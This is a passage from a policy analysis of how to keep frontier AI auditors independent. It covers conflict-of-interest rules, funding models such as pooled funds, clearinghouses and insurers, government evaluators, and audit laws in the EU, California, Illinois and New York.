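The lead auditor should own no shares in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. The ban covers only the lead because many experts on frontier AI hold such shares, and shareholders in private companies often cannot sell quickly. Auditing firms should also keep audits strictly separate from consulting. This would be awkward for Accenture, which is a business partner of the company it evaluates.

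Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. If a long wait would rule out too many specialists, a developer's recent employee could work on the audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. The lead auditor could then become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. Partly for this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

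The proposed oversight board would enforce these rules. It resembles the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created after the Enron scandal. It would set standards and accredit auditors, and it could fine them or withdraw their credentials. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the re-checkers did in Gujarat. To prevent capture, the board would include many people from outside both AI and auditing, get its funding from several sources and perhaps let several governments appoint and remove members.

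Such a board would still face political risk. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate dropped the provision.

*Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't treat the safeguards as sufficient, because the auditor would still want to be hired again. It calls for progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but recommends none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work.

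### A limit on income from one client

Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their firm's annual fees. An evaluator would need at least ten clients to stay within a 10% limit, or at least seven for a 15% limit, and there may not be that many frontier companies willing to pay for an evaluation.

The table shows how much an evaluator with at most five possible frontier clients would have to earn elsewhere to comply with different limits.

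| Yearly payments from frontier companies | Largest client's share without other income | Other income needed for a 10% limit | For a 15% limit | For a 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pay £1 million each | 20% | £5 million | £1.7 million | None |
| One pays £2 million, four pay £500,000 each | 50% | £16 million | £9.3 million | £4 million |
| One pays £2 million, the others nothing | 100% | £18 million | £11.3 million | £6 million |

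Each figure is the largest payment divided by the limit, minus the total from frontier companies. In the middle row, £2 million divided by 10% is £20 million, and the evaluator already earns £4 million from frontier companies, so it needs another £16 million.

The evaluator could earn that money by testing chatbots for banks, for example, but it would then be mainly a bank-testing firm with a small frontier team. Selling consulting instead might create a new conflict of interest. A strict limit also favours large consultancies, which can meet it without changing anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that frontier AI may need a higher threshold but does not name one. A 25% limit that falls as the market grows would be more realistic today than a 10% limit, especially if evaluators also publish each client's share of their revenue.

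An income limit also misses in-kind support. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 in tokens, paid for with OpenAI's credits. METR accepts no fees from AI companies, so OpenAI's share of its income would be zero. Any limit should count free tokens at their market price.

### Donors and pooled funds

Philanthropy lets an evaluator refuse a developer's money, but it can create a similar dependence on a donor. If the 10% rule applied to donors, Epoch AI would far exceed the limit, since one funder accounts for nearly all of its listed donations. Donors can also lose interest or run out of money. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) consider philanthropic support too unpredictable and too small to sustain the field.

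One proposal is for the leading AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, this would be roughly $10–50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Five companies would contribute $50–250 million a year in total, enough for many investigations on the scale of METR's. The formula would have to count rented computing power, since Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of theirs and might otherwise pay very little.

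An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would have to rotate after a set period with one company. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

The companies could still steer a fund they pay for. They might press for an administrator who avoids awkward topics, write eligibility rules that exclude a persistent critic, or threaten to withhold next year's contribution. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, provide the initial money and recruit the founding members, which would give the industry influence from the start. But the companies are also competitors, so OpenAI has little reason to protect Anthropic from a harsh report. The fund is therefore more likely to neglect risks that embarrass all of them than to favour one company.

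A law could make the contributions compulsory and fix them several years ahead, so that contributors could not threaten to withhold money. The PCAOB is a precedent, since it gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies and securities brokers. But that fee pays for overseeing auditors, and each company still pays for its own audit.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes further and proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Participating companies would pay a fee to fund the auditors. Of the designs, this is the closest to the Gujarat reform, because developers would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly.

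Because the fee would be opt-in, a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. The government could press developers to join, for example by buying AI systems only from participants. Without such pressure, the clearinghouse might mostly audit the companies that need auditing least.

Assignment also depends on having enough auditors. Suppose three organisations can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. If one has just audited the same developer and another has one of the developer's competitors as an investor, the clearinghouse has only one left. The developer may have good reason to object to that one too, perhaps because some of the auditor's staff are about to start work at a rival. A right to object for stated reasons would deal with that problem, but an unlimited veto would give the choice of auditor back to the developer.

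The Federation of American Scientists worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It cites *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss agency commissioners. It presents the clearinghouse as a way for agencies to keep a meaningful role by overseeing private auditors. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same partisan pressure, and an official who assigns auditors to companies would be an obvious target for lobbying.

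### Governments as evaluators

A government evaluator needs no fees or donations, and it may have access to classified knowledge about weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff at the start of 2026, and puts METR and Apollo Research at no more than about 70 people combined.

Governments have their own interests, though. In 2025 Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services, so its AI Security Institute tests the products of companies that the government wants to work with. Political priorities can also change quickly, and a new minister can redirect an institute's work without altering any report. That same year the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though neither change shows that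 anyone altered a test result.

The conflict exists at state level too. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's agencies have gained access to Anthropic's Claude tools. The state will also decide which organisations qualify to verify AI models.

Government institutes can also depend on developers for access, as those in Britain and the United States do. In the EU, however, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigating. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and fine a developer that refuses access. These investigative powers don't guarantee that anyone will test every new model before its release.

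The experts may come from a scientific panel. According to EUR-Lex, the Commission should choose the panel's members on objective criteria after a public call. They must be independent of AI providers.

An institute can better resist political pressure if it has a budget fixed for several years, a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, and a duty to publish. Testing by more than one country would also help, because a government that softened its findings would risk being contradicted by another.

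### Insurers that bear the loss

An insurer that pays for accidents has good reason to want an accurate estimate of how likely they are, so *Frontier AI Auditing* considers insurers natural clients for auditors. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and would benefit from this arrangement.

An insurer's incentive to investigate risks stops at the policy limit. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million. An accident that causes $400 million in damage costs the insurer $400 million. One that causes $40 billion in damage, 100 times as much, costs it $500 million, only 25% more. An insurer also has no reason to investigate harms for which nobody can successfully sue its client.

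Koivula and Tlaie propose that insurers charge less to developers that undergo credible assessments, but they acknowledge that this would require strong liability laws and that AI's systemic and global risks make it difficult. Insurance is more promising for a bank's chatbot, because leaks of customer records are common enough for insurers to learn from past claims and a policy can usually cover the losses.

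### Fathom's licensed verifiers

Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, promotes independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government approves to judge AI systems. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California bill that introduced them.

The original bill would have rewarded developers for certification with civil immunity for harm caused by the certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows a weaker protection, a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut in court.

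Legal protection would have created demand for verification, but it would also have made a lenient verifier very valuable to developers. A developer could have chosen and paid the verifier, then used its certificate as a legal defense against people harmed by the model. The state could have withdrawn a bad verifier's approval, but probably only after someone noticed the problem.

Legislators removed this protection and dropped a planned state commission on AI standards. Under the enacted text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. This greatly reduces both the benefit of finding a lenient verifier and the incentive to hire any verifier. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the late changes but still called a state framework premature.

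Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?* (2026), a vendor's blog post, describes a June 2026 discussion draft in the U.S. House that would require large developers to use such verifiers.

### What the law requires in December 2026

When laws in Europe and the United States require an outside audit or evaluation, they generally leave the company to choose and pay the evaluator. The AI Office's power to send its own experts is an exception.

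| Law | Outside check | Main rules on independence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yearly audit of the largest platforms and search engines | No related consulting for a year before or after; ten-year limit; no contingent payment |
| EU AI Act's code of practice | Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions; signing is voluntary | Evaluators must be independent and qualified; the Commission is developing scores |
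| California's SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No audit required | Auditors of compliance with state law must register from 2029 and follow conflict-of-interest rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | No audit required | None for auditors |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audit of large frontier developers from 2028 | No shared financial interest; no contingent payment |

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, but it is the best available test of such rules. It bars an auditor from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before and after the audit. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and respond to any criticism with a published plan or an explanation. Article 37 does not limit the share of an auditor's income that may come from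 one platform.

The first reports appeared in late 2024 and came largely from big accounting and consulting firms. Ernst & Young audited the services of both Google and Meta. Many of the reports found that a platform had broken at least one obligation, even though the platforms chose and paid the auditors. But the law left important terms vague, and the Commission's detailed rules have platforms give auditors the benchmarks that the platforms use to judge their own compliance. Even a tough auditor may then find only that a platform missed its own target. Some auditors also declined to draw conclusions about matters that the Commission was already investigating, which were probably the ones the public most wanted to know about.

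The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk. They don't have to if a model is as safe as another that has already passed an assessment, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. *Frontier AI Auditing* noted in January that Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed the code.

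Under the code, much depends on which evaluators count as independent and qualified. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a July workshop on this question, and in October the Commission published a summary, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The summary gives the Office's current views, which may change.

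In the United States, Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. The law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so even the largest is less than 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that developers must publish a summary and a redacted version of each audit report. California does not require audits but will register auditors.

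The auditor must be competent and must not share a financial interest with the developer. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the Illinois law creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. An evaluator that loses its reputation in Illinois could therefore keep working for any developer willing to hire it.

New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same model as the Illinois and California laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but neither New York's law nor California's requires an audit. California's SB 53 relies on developers to disclose their safety practices and gives government bodies a role in verifying them (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

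California's two newer laws deal with the auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. These organisations may accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. They must also report changes in funding that affect their independence and explain any redactions in the documents they submit.

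AB 1405 is stricter about individuals. From January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California's AI rules without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own work or discuss a job with the company during the audit. Nobody who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months may take part. AB 1405 would therefore prohibit job talks during the audits it regulates, which AEF-1's question about current employment does not cover.

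An earlier draft of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Legislators removed that rule, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the company the day after she finishes the audit.

The register will rely mainly on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor after an investigation, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to routinely repeat a sample of audits. In 2025 the state agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

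More states may follow. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition supports such laws and testified for the California bills.

### Who would still qualify

Strict rules would shrink a field that is already small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialised organisations and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation.

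How many people a rule excludes depends on how it defines a tie. Imagine 30 specialists in biological risk, 20 of whom recently worked for one of four developers, five at each. If the rule only bars people from auditing a recent employer, 25 are eligible for each audit. Barring anyone who recently worked for any frontier developer leaves ten. The narrower rule would still let a former OpenAI employee with OpenAI shares audit Anthropic, so it needs to cover shares in competitors too. Academic researchers could enlarge the pool. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training them as auditors, and letting people without accreditation do limited technical work in the meantime.

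In Europe, strict criteria could backfire by leaving so few qualified evaluators that more developers can say they searched and found none. The Commission could prevent this by publishing a list of evaluators who meet its criteria and have time for new work.

Accreditation can also protect established firms from competition. Nineteen evaluation organisations commented at the Commission's workshop on criteria that it may later use to score them. Their experience makes them useful advisers, but they would benefit from criteria that reward a long record of past evaluations. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so companies that will later be audited will also have a say. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules don't have to meet the law's separate independence standards. This avoids duplication,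 but it gives accounting firms an advantage over small nonprofits that may understand the models better.

Business groups make a different objection. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 because there were no objective standards for AI audits yet, and warned that a register without them would "breed distrust". The chamber's members might have to pay for audits, but it has a point. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) takes calls for outside assessment seriously, but says it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to.

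This is a reason to be careful about what a licence certifies. For now, a regulator can more easily check whether an auditor owns shares, discusses jobs with the company or keeps adequate records than whether its verdict on a model is right. A developer that advertises a "state-registered" audit may lead customers to think the regulator has checked the verdict. California anticipated part of this problem by requiring its register to state that registration is not an endorsement.
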